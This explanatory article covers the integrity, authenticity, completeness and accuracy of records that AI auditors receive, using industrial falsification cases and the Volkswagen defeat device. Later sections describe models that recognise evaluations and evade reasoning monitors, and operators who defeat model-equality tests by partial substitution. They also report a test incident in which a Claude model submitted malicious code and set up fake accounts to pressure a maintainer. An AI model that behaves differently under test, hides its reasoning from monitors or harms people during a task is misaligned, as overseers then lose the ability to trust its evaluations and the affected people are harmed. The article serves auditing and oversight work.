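# Integrity and authenticity of records presented to AI auditors

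## What an auditor needs to know about a record

An AI audit is an independent check of an AI system, or of the company that builds or runs it, against stated criteria. For the most capable systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Most of that information reaches the auditor as records, which here means any log, document, measurement or certificate offered as evidence. The audited company, or software under its control, usually wrote them. Financial auditors and product inspectors have long had to rely on records written by the companies they check, and some companies have deceived them badly. AI auditors face a new version of this problem, since the system under audit may itself have written the records.

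### Four properties of a record

Zhao (2026) constructed a small teaching case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A firm runs an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools). The agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm tells its auditor that "a person approves every external email" and hands over the agent's log for March 2026. Two other programs keep their own logs. An authorization server issues a permission (a "grant") once a signed-in person has approved sending an email, and every outgoing email has to pass through a mail gateway.

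The server, agent and gateway logs agree about one email sent on 4 March. The server logged at 10:02:11 that the user Alvarez had approved this recipient and this attachment, the agent logged sending the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery a second later. On 6 March, the agent sent an attachment to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, under Alvarez's account, but the server logged no approval. The agent's log is also missing one email, since it lists only three with attachments while the gateway lists four delivered from the agent's account.

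Whether the agent's log is a good record depends on which of four properties one asks about. A record has *integrity* if nobody has changed it since it was made. It has *authenticity* if it comes from the source and time marked on it. It has *completeness* if it includes every event it should, and *accuracy* if the events in it happened as described.

The log in Zhao's case carries a valid signature, which is some evidence of integrity and authenticity. The fourth email puts the log's completeness in doubt, but a person may have sent it from the agent's account, in which case it never belonged in the log. Accuracy is harder to judge. The entry for the press email may accurately record a click, but it does not record an approval as the firm's policy defines it, which requires a grant from the server. A reader who takes the click for an approval is mistaken even if nobody forged the entry.

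A record can have integrity, authenticity, completeness or accuracy without having any of the other three. Suppose an employee makes up the whole March log on 2 April, leaves out several emails, invents the approvals, and locks the file away. If nobody changes it afterwards, the log has integrity, but it isn't authentic, complete or accurate. If the agent did write the log in March, what remains of it is authentic, even if the agent entered approvals that nobody gave and an engineer later cut two embarrassing lines. A log that someone rebuilds from the gateway with a line for every email is complete, even if that person guesses the approvers, passes it off as the agent's work, and alters it the night before the audit. A forged log with three true entries under the agent's name is accurate, even if it omits the fourth email and somebody has already edited it twice.

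### How a record misleads, and who could cause it

Four parties are in a position to compromise an AI system's records. The first is the agent together with its harness, the software that runs the agent and usually writes its log. The second is the operator, the organisation that runs the audited system. The third is the provider, which supplies the underlying model, and the fourth is the host, which owns the machines. One company may fill several of these roles.

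| What goes wrong | Property at risk | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged conditions: the measurement is real, but the system behaves differently under test | Accuracy, as a description of ordinary use | A model that can tell a test from real use; a provider or operator that tunes the system for the test |
| Invention: the record describes something that never happened | Accuracy, often authenticity | The agent, in its own entries; the operator or provider, in any document they write |
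| Later alteration | Integrity | Whoever can write to the storage: operator, provider, host, or an agent with access to its own log files |
| Omission | Completeness | An agent that acts outside the logged path; an operator or provider that switches logging off or hands over a selection |
| Destruction | Completeness, and with it the means of testing everything else | Operator, provider or host; an agent with permission to delete |
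| Swap: a genuine record of another system, version or period | Authenticity | An operator or provider that tests one version and deploys another; a host that runs different software from what the customer ordered |

The table lists opportunities, but a gap in the evidence does not prove that anyone took one. In Zhao's case, another email has no matching grant because the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao advises reporting the lost log as a record-keeping failure and leaving open whether the email broke the policy. That seems right, but it means an operator with something to hide may prefer a missing log to a damning one, which is one reason the law punishes the destruction of records separately.

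The opportunities differ from record to record because an AI audit draws on many kinds of material. Training logs hold the data, settings and model versions of each training run. Evaluation logs hold the test questions, the model's answers and the scores. Once the system is in use, inference logs record requests to the model and its replies, and agent logs record actions. Other records include safety documentation, approvals and waivers, and compute accounts, which show which chips ran what and for how long. Brundage and colleagues list compute allocation among the things an auditor should see, along with training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Compute accounts are useful because a training run that appears nowhere else still has to use chips, and a cloud company that rents them out may have its own billing record of the hours.

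Safety documentation is among the weaker kinds of evidence because it is someone's summary of other records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that model cards and similar documents describe a system at one release, and that people often compile them by hand from internal notes and dashboards.

Those other records may be hard to assemble. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, which prompts and settings it was using, and who approved its release. In many current deployments, that information is scattered across experiment trackers, software-release logs, configuration files and email threads, and the company that supplied the base model holds some of it. Ojewale and colleagues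 propose a single tamper-evident trail that links the technical events to the approvals. Until companies keep such a trail, even an honest bank will give its auditor an incomplete file, and the auditor will have trouble distinguishing it from a dishonest bank's file.

### Hashes and signatures

Two tools from cryptography turn up in almost every proposal for protecting records.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and any change to the data gives a different one. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello", with a capital, gives one that begins 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to alter a document while keeping its hash. The gateway in Zhao's case computes the hash of every attachment it delivers.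 If that hash matches the one in the grant, the auditor can tell, without opening the file, that the file that left the firm is the one Alvarez approved.

A hash stored next to a log does not protect it from tampering, because whoever edits the log can also compute a new hash and replace the old one. Comparing hashes reveals the edit only if the auditor obtained the original hash before the edit or gets it from someone the editor cannot influence.

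A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses this private key to sign, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In a toy example of RSA, one of the oldest schemes, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the hash of a log entry is 4.

- To sign, the signer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after division by 33. That remainder, 16, is the signature.
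- To check, anyone raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and again keeps the remainder after division by 33. The result is 4, which matches the hash.
- If someone changes the entry so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still leads back to 4, and the check fails.

With numbers this small, a forger could factor 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the private key in a minute. Real keys use numbers with more than six hundred digits, and there is no publicly known practical way to factor them.

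A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these data. It doesn't show that the data are true, and it doesn't establish the date unless an outside party vouches for it. The identity of the key holder matters most, because an operator that holds the key to its own log can rewrite the log and sign it again, and the new version will pass every check that the old one passed. The firm in Zhao's case could rewrite its agent log this way, because no outside party holds an earlier fingerprint of it.

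### What financial auditors test, and how sure they are

Accountants separated some of these properties long before AI agents existed. ISA 315, the international auditing standard on identifying risks of misstatement, uses the term "assertions" for the claims that managers make, explicitly or implicitly, when they present a company's accounts. Two of these are *occurrence*, the claim that the recorded events happened, and *completeness*, the claim that the company recorded every event it should have.

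Auditors test occurrence and completeness separately because the tests run in opposite directions. To test occurrence, the auditor picks an entry in the books and looks for evidence of the thing it records, such as a delivery note for a sale. To test completeness, the auditor starts outside the books, for example with a bank's reply to a direct question, and looks for the matching entry. The first test can't replace the second, because an omitted item is never among the entries the auditor picks. In the email case, an auditor who starts from the three logged emails will find each of them at the gateway, but has to start from the gateway to find the fourth, which was not logged.

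Companies also have different reasons to fail the occurrence and completeness tests. They tend to invent sales and leave out debts. An AI company under pressure would presumably invent approvals and passed tests, and leave out incidents, so its auditor should check approvals for occurrence and incidents for completeness.

International standards require a financial auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance", which they define as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Auditors examine samples, rely on evidence that is mostly persuasive rather than conclusive, and are not expected under the standards to be experts in authenticating documents. A careful forgery can therefore get past an auditor who did everything the standards require. AI auditing has no settled equivalent of reasonable assurance yet. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, but only the highest level, which is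 not yet feasible, would rule out significant deception by the audited company.

### The duty to keep logs in the European Union

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring by the deployer, the Act's term for roughly what an auditor would call the operator. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. These are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

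The duty does not bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

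Article 12 does not address tampering. It does not require a signature, a copy outside the operator's reach, or a log written by anyone other than the audited party. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that a regulator may ask six months later for proof that nobody modified the log, and that ordinary application logs sit on infrastructure that someone controls and can edit unnoticed. The 2026 amendment allows fines for operators directly supervised by the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, if they answer its requests with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The fines are a deterrent, but the AI Office would first have to discover that the information was false.

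*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a different complaint about what companies log to satisfy Article 12. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures lie in how people delegate and oversee. The click in the agent's chat window is a fair example. Richer logs would help an auditor see whether Alvarez had opened the attachment, but if the agent's harness writes those too, the auditor has no more reason to trust them.

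Two unfinished standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, are meant to supply the missing detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, and according to Zhao it had been at stage 50.20, a step within that stage, since 28 August. According to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, prEN 18229-1 was open for enquiry from 28 May to 27 July 2026. Zhao found it listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, expects it to become a harmonised standard under the Act, which would let companies that follow it presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The May text of prEN 18229-1, published as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC,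 has a clause on log protection and relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for part of its requirements.

The international draft of November 2025, circulated in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), describes "validation and integrity checking" as ensuring that log data are "accurate, complete and has not been tampered with". This groups three of the four properties as if one check could cover them, and the draft lists such checking only among the things that logging "can include". Its binding requirements are weaker on this point. Logging functions must produce logs that represent events accurately, and the organisation must identify its own requirements for protecting integrity. If the final text keeps that wording, two operators that had each identified suitable requirements could both follow the standard, even if one lodged signed fingerprints of its log with an outsider every hour and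 the other kept an editable file.

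## Systems that behave differently under test: Volkswagen and AI models

Signed fingerprints protect a log after it is written. They would not have exposed the Volkswagen group, which between 2009 and 2015 sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that limited pollution during official tests and let it rise on the road. The laboratory instruments correctly measured the exhaust during the half hour on the test bench, and nobody had to alter the readings afterwards. The test records had integrity and authenticity, but they misled regulators, who reasonably took them as evidence of how the cars ran in ordinary driving.

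### How the software recognised a test

American emissions tests take place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The driver follows a published speed profile. The main profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Publishing the profile makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also gives manufacturers all the information they need to recognise when a car is being tested.

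Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, took apart the firmware of the Bosch engine control unit in the affected cars. They had an authenticity problem of their own, because Bosch's technical documents reached them through car-tuning websites, so they checked the key parts against the code itself. At the centre was a single value, 1 for test mode and 0 for normal driving. Bosch had labelled it the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen, which suggests something to do with engine noise. In a version from December 2009 it worked like this:

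1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were so wide that almost any start, in a laboratory or on a street, set the value to 1.
2. As the car moved, the software tracked the distance covered and the time since the car first passed a set speed.
3. It compared the two figures with seven pairs of curves. Each pair marked the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered by that moment if it was following a particular test profile.
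4. Once the car strayed outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the trip. When it had ruled out all seven, it set the value to 0.

Other triggers, such as a count of engine revolutions, could end test mode. By default, the software treated every trip as a test. This made sense for Volkswagen because it could have lost its certificate if the software missed a real test, while a few minutes of clean driving on the way to work had little downside.

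The value then altered many engine settings, including exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some exhaust back into the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides (NOx), the pollutants at issue. More recirculation also produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a New York State complaint that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the rules required 120,000. In the larger 3.0-litre engines, Audi's engineers cut the dose of a urea solution that neutralises NOx. Drivers then needed fewer refills, and the cars didn't need a bigger tank that would have taken up boot space.

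The cars originally started in test mode by default. In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in that mode. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the US Justice Department, the engineers changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode when they recognised a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel, which isn't turned during a dynamometer test. Employees told regulators that the software update would improve the cars.

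Volkswagen's file contained one falsehood, an omission. An application for a certificate had to list and justify every device that adjusted the emissions controls in response to speed, temperature or similar signals, and the company left out the software that made its cars behave differently under test. A regulator who checked only the measurements could not have known. Once the mechanism was known, Contag and colleagues searched 926 firmware images for it and found a potential defeat device, the legal term for such software, in 406 of them.

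### Three cars on Californian roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in real traffic. Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three cars fitted with portable measuring equipment over five routes in California and reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). The university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), later identified the cars in a slide presentation and put the project's award at about $69,387.

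| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the US limit | NOx in California's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| VW Jetta | 15 to 35 | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| VW Passat | 5 to 20 | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below 1, except about 10 on a hilly rural route | No laboratory test |

The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, where it averaged six times the NOx limit, though it met the standard on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Mechanical faults and cold engines were poor explanations, because a scan had found no fault codes in any of the cars and the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than cold ones. Thompson and colleagues nevertheless confined their conclusions to these three vehicles. Getting the discrepancy explained required someone with more power than a university.

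That took the regulators about seventeen months. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and supervisors decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014, employees told the California Air Resources Board (CARB) that driving patterns and technical issues caused the gap. In March 2015, Audi staff falsely assured CARB that the 3.0-litre cars did not have the problem, and CARB approved the 2016 models the next day.

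The threat to withhold certificates for Volkswagen's 2016 cars finally led to disclosure. Supervisors approved a script that would have kept the defeat device secret at a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015, but one employee disobeyed it and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its public notice of violation on 18 September.

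Between the August and September meetings, the company's American lawyers prepared an order to preserve documents. An in-house lawyer in Germany warned engineers that the order was coming and suggested that they check what they had, which several took as advice to delete documents. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked an outside engineering firm to do the same. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files.

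Volkswagen pleaded guilty on 10 March 2017 to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and the court accepted a $2.8 billion penalty (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*). A civil settlement announced in January 2017 added $1.5 billion (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*).

### Did on-road testing work?

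The EPA wrote to manufacturers in September 2015 that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). The European Union now requires new models to pass a test on ordinary roads with portable equipment, as well as one in the laboratory, before they are approved.

Later data suggest that the change worked for new cars. Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025), in *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, followed vehicles on Slovenian roads in a car fitted with instruments, usually for about a minute and a half each. They measured 406 vehicles in 2017 and 256 in 2023. Diesel cars approved under the on-road rules emitted 86% less NOx per kilogram of fuel than those approved just before. This is good evidence because a car cannot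 detect that another car is measuring it. TU Dresden (2025) also concludes, from a decade of roadside readings across Europe, that on-road tests finally brought diesel NOx into line with the rules. Yang, Rushton and Tate (2025), in *Detected or not*, ask whether emissions from the newest models have fallen below what roadside instruments can detect.

The 86% comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory cycle at around the same time, so not all of it is due to road testing. The rules also did not clean up cars already sold. The median for all diesel cars in the Slovenian samples fell only from 12.55 to 8.86 grams per kilogram of fuel between 2017 and 2023. ICCT reviewed 1,400 government tests of older diesels under controlled conditions and found NOx at levels it considers suspicious in 85% of tests on Euro 5 cars and 77% of tests on the next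 generation, Euro 6 cars from before the reform. If ICCT's suspicion is correct, the practice went well beyond Volkswagen. Owners can also still tamper with a car after it passes.

### Auditing one model and deploying another

An AI company that wanted to mislead an auditor could show the auditor one model and give its customers another, which would be simpler than using seven pairs of curves.

A milder case occurred in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick near the top, but it belonged to a different version from the download. Meta had described that version as an "experimental chat version", as quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. LMArena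 replied, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. They show long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena ranked the downloadable version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

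Meta answered that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta vice-president, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included "Experimental". This only partly excuses Meta, because the name did not indicate that the score did not apply to the downloadable model. Like Volkswagen's exhaust readings, the votes were genuine, but they were for a different version from the one released. Users noticed the mismatch because they could compare the released model's answers with those on the site, a comparison that the auditor of a closed model has to arrange.

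The usual method is a two-sample test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same model often differ, and the auditor has to compare the spread of answers. Suppose the audited model answers yes to a yes-or-no prompt 70 times in 100, and the service that customers use answers yes 50 times in 100. If the two were the same model, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about four times in a thousand. With only ten answers from each, 7 yeses against 5 would not be good evidence that the models differ, because chance often produces a gap at least that large.

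For longer answers, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a score for how similar two pieces of text are. Call the audited model's answers A and the service's answers B:

discrepancy = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If A and B come from the same model, an answer from A resembles those in B about as much as it resembles the rest of A, so the result is close to zero. To check whether a larger result could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the result each time. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across a range of alterations, so it detected a typical altered model about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial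 services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

A difference means the company has something to explain, but it does not prove deceit. A host may have rounded the model's numbers to save memory, a common practice called quantisation, without thinking of it as a substitution.

A determined operator can also defeat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several detection methods against providers who quantise the model, send only some requests to a substitute, or recognise test questions and answer those with the real model. Methods that relied only on text struggled to detect subtle or adaptive substitutions. Partial substitution is hard to catch because it shrinks the difference that the auditor has to measure. If the operator in the yes-or-no example diverts one request in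 ten, the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 2. The sample needed grows with the square of that reduction, so the auditor needs roughly 10,000 answers from each side instead of 100. Access to the probabilities that the model assigned to each word helps considerably, but many services do not provide it. Hardware that signs a statement of which model is running would be more direct, for auditors willing to trust the hardware.

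A service that recognises an auditor's questions can behave differently when answering them, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests. The natural defence is to query the service from ordinary customer accounts, with prompts that look like ordinary work. The auditor has to keep doing this because an operator can change the model the day after the report. Brundage and colleagues therefore want continuous automated monitoring of a service's behaviour and configuration, and audit findings that expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

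### A model that recognises the test

None of this helps if the auditor and the customers get the same model but it behaves differently when it takes a situation for a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline and 50% for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then.

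OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports increased signs that the model knew when it was under evaluation. In some tests the model also got better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The combination is worse than either finding alone because evaluators often learn that a model suspects a test from what it writes in its reasoning. A test log with no such remark is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

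The UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, covers a cybersecurity test that July in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. This is evidence against the charitable explanation that the model thought it was all an exercise, though the model may not have believed what it was told.

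Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, and they also remarked more often that they were being tested. An auditor who saw only the attack rates would record an improvement, though the rates could also have fallen just because the newer models were better at spotting the institute's scenarios.

The comparison with Volkswagen is useful up to this point, since in both cases an honest measurement of the same product that people use fails to describe its ordinary behaviour, but it breaks down over intent. Volkswagen's engineers designed the defeat device, some of them objected to it, and supervisors approved it. Prosecutors could find the emails, and researchers could find the code. A model can respond differently to tests without anyone having designed it to. This behaviour could emerge from training on text that describes AI evaluations, or from many rounds of reward in artificial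 settings that resemble them. The provider may then know no more about it than the auditor, and have no incriminating document to hand over or delete. A provider could also train such behaviour in on purpose, and an auditor would have trouble telling from the test results alone which had happened.

Road testing, the remedy for cars, is also hard to apply to AI models. A car being tested in traffic is about as dangerous as any other car there, so regulators could make the emissions test almost identical to normal use. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent would attack a stranger's software cannot responsibly give it a real stranger's software to attack. The July incident happened in a test that ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Evaluators can vary the cues and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as the institute did. They can also compare test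 results with samples of the model's ordinary work after release, which is the nearest equivalent to following a car down a Slovenian road, but the logs of that work usually come from the operator.

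## Falsified test and certification data in manufacturing

Volkswagen's laboratory readings were real, but other manufacturers have changed readings after a test or filled in certificates without doing the test. Their customers received numbers, a pass mark and an employee's signature, much like the evidence an AI company gives its auditor.

### Readings changed after the test

Sapa Profiles, a company in Portland, Oregon, made aluminium extrusions, which are lengths of metal pushed through a shaped opening. To certify a batch, a technician used a machine to stretch a sample slowly until it tore. The test measured the stress at which the metal deformed permanently, the most stress it could bear, and how far it stretched before breaking. If the figures were too low, the plant had to retest the batch or scrap it.

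From 1996 to 2015, staff at Sapa often altered test results. Its parent company admitted the details in the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019). At one plant, employees changed about 2,019 results by hand, affecting more than 200 customers. The laboratory wrote its results on a form and faxed it to the plant. The plant manager, who was colour-blind and sometimes used the wrong colour of ink, then turned a 1 into a 7 or covered a failing number with correction fluid.

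In spring 2002, two contractors ordered about 45 extrusions from Sapa for joints in US government rockets and missiles. One contractor's metal failed testing twice, and Sapa told the contractor. Sapa then made a third batch and sent four samples to an outside laboratory, where all four failed. This time the plant changed a 5 to an 8 on the laboratory's form, whited out another result, and shipped the metal with false certificates. Some of it reached the US Missile Defense Agency.

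The outside laboratory did its job, but the plant passed the results to the customers and could edit them first. An AI company that hires an independent evaluator and forwards the report itself could edit it too, so the auditor should get the report directly from the evaluator.

In a second scheme, laboratory supervisor Dennis Balius and his technicians used computers in Sapa's main laboratory to alter at least 4,126 test results for about 251 customers. Balius wrote instructions for correcting typing errors, which the laboratory used to teach new technicians how to change failing results to passing ones. In emails, he asked technicians to "bump" or "move" a number.

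NASA blames Sapa's metal for the loss of two climate satellites, in 2009 and 2011. The protective shell around each satellite did not fully open during launch, and the Los Angeles Times (2019) put the losses at more than $700 million. Sapa disputes that its metal was the cause, and the settlement did not establish the cause. The company made about $1.8 million in profit on the affected orders. It agreed to pay $46 million and plead guilty to mail fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*. Balius received a three-year prison sentence.

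Kobe Steel, Japan's third-largest steelmaker, had a similar problem at many more sites. Staff changed inspection data to match what customers had ordered and made up figures for products nobody had measured. Kobe Steel (2018) counted 525 affected customers by October 2017 and another 163 in cases that emerged later. Fortune (2017) reported that about 4% of the aluminium and copper products the company shipped in the year to August 2017 had false labels, and that the practice possibly went back ten years. The chief executive resigned, though Insurance Journal (2018) noted continuing doubts about the company's culture.

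Test data at Kobe Steel was easy to alter. The company found in its own analysis (Kobe Steel, 2017) that the people who collected test results could falsify them, that production and quality departments could change results already in the system, and that managers could give themselves permission to do so.

Some of the metal with falsified test data may still have met the customer's requirements. Certain plants had set internal limits stricter than their customers' limits, as an early warning of trouble, and then banned shipping anything that missed them. Staff who could not meet the internal limits changed the test results. A false certificate therefore does not prove that the product was bad, which helps explain how the people involved could believe they were doing no harm.

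### Certificates from a random-number program

Mitsubishi Electric's factory in Nagasaki makes air conditioners for trains. Some customers' contracts required a cooling test under a Japanese industrial standard, JIS E 6602, with air from outside the carriage at 33°C and air from inside at 28°C. The test room on the production line had no partition, so it could not hold air at two temperatures. A proper test required moving each unit by crane to a separate laboratory for two or three hours, while a single line built up to ten small units a day.

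Staff had been testing the units at room temperature instead since 1985 at the latest. Customers still wanted certificates, sometimes for 20 or 30 units at once, and each certificate needed a long list of readings such as voltage, current, air flow and temperatures. *調査報告書* (Investigation Report, 2021), by Mitsubishi Electric's investigative committee, describes the solution one tester found in about 1990, a program that took the readings from the original development test, varied them randomly within the permitted tolerance, and produced a certificate for each unit.

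Team leaders handed the program down for three decades. One told the committee about being shocked on first seeing it and asking whether it was wrong. The previous leader replied that they had always done it this way. The factory shipped up to 73,986 units to 93 customers over the period, though only some of the contracts required the standard test.

A hash or a signature would not have exposed these certificates, because the data was false when the program wrote it and nobody changed it afterward. A statistical check might have. Suppose the program spread its numbers evenly across the tolerance band, though "random" could mean other things. Real readings tend to cluster around their average. If the band reaches three standard deviations (a measure of spread) on either side of the average, only about 4% of real readings fall in the outer third of the band, against 33% of evenly spread ones.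 In a batch of 30 certificates, that is about one reading against ten. A better program would imitate the clustering, so an auditor could treat a strange pattern as a warning, but a normal one is only weak evidence that the readings are real.

One customer got real tests by requiring a continuous record of the readings during the test. A former quality manager told the committee that the only way to get this record was to run the test properly. An AI auditor can similarly ask for every question, answer and timing from an evaluation, as well as the scores. The customer's requirement worked in Nagasaki because the program could not produce such a record. Since a language model can write a plausible transcript, the extra data is now weaker evidence unless the auditor can check it against something else.

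### Tests done badly, or on another product

A lab can also falsify test data by running real tests improperly. Balius told technicians to run Sapa's stretching machine faster than the standard allowed, and to slow it down before customers or auditors visited. He also had samples cut to the wrong shape, and after a failure he accepted a single retest when the standard required two passes.

Mitsubishi Electric's *Update on investigation into improper quality control practices and implementation of reform* (2021) reports that, until 2011, the company's Nagasaki factory passed new designs that reached at least 95% of their rated cooling capacity, instead of requiring 100%. This affected up to 17,121 units. The company later argued that these designs did reach 100% after allowing for the permitted variation in test temperature and humidity. The argument may be right, but the factory should have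 made it to its customers before selling them the units.

The same factory used an old compressor's test results for a new model without asking customers, and shipped 1,002 units of the new model. AI developers will be tempted to reuse old results too, because they release new versions often and a full evaluation is slow. Reuse may be reasonable if the change is small. A Japanese standard introduced in 2013 allows it for compressors if the customer agrees.

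Another Mitsubishi Electric factory, in Kani, made about 2.19 million electrical switches between 2013 and 2021 with a different resin from the one that UL, an American certification body, had approved. UL inspected the factory regularly, but the factory hid the discrepancy by showing the inspectors false diagrams and similar material, so they were comparing the certificate with the factory's own documents.

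### Forged certificates for aircraft parts

AOG Technics, a British trader in aircraft parts, did not test the parts it sold. Its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, ran it from a home office in Surrey and sold more than 60,000 engine parts between January 2019 and July 2023, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Thousands of the parts were second-hand. An aircraft part needs a release certificate attesting to its origin and condition. Zamora doctored genuine certificates and invented employees, according to LexisNexis' *SFO secures prison sentence for aircraft engine parts fraud*.

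When the fraud came out, British, European and American regulators issued safety alerts that effectively grounded the Airbus A320s and Boeing 737s containing AOG Technics parts (Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case*). In February 2026 the court sentenced Zamora to four years and eight months in prison. Airline Routes & Ground Services quoted the judge as describing a "more or less complete undermining" of the safety rules.

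A forged certificate is a failure of authenticity. In principle it is the easiest kind of falsification to catch, because the buyer only has to ask the supposed issuer whether it issued the document. Few buyers probably did, since AOG stayed in business for so long.

### How the cases came to light

| Case | What exposed it | What had missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sapa, changes by hand | Investigators asked for the original paper forms | Customers, for at least ten years |
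| Sapa, changes by computer | The company's quality staff and lawyers, during an investigation of the earlier changes | Customer visits, laboratory audits and the lawyers' first interviews |
| Kobe Steel | An internal comparison of test reports with raw data | A group-wide check in 2016 that covered only legal and public standards |
| Mitsubishi Electric, cooling tests | An employee who was planning to automate inspections | Group-wide checks in 2016, 2017 and 2018; customers' factory visits |
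| Mitsubishi Electric, switches | An internal investigation | The same three checks; UL's regular inspections |
| AOG Technics | An engineer at the airline TAP and the engine maker Safran, which identified a fake certificate | Airlines, parts suppliers and repair firms |

Scheduled audits have been poor at detecting falsified test and certification data. Most of these cases came to light when someone compared a certificate with an earlier source or one closer to the original, or when someone looked closely for an unrelated reason. None of the exposures began with a statistical anomaly.

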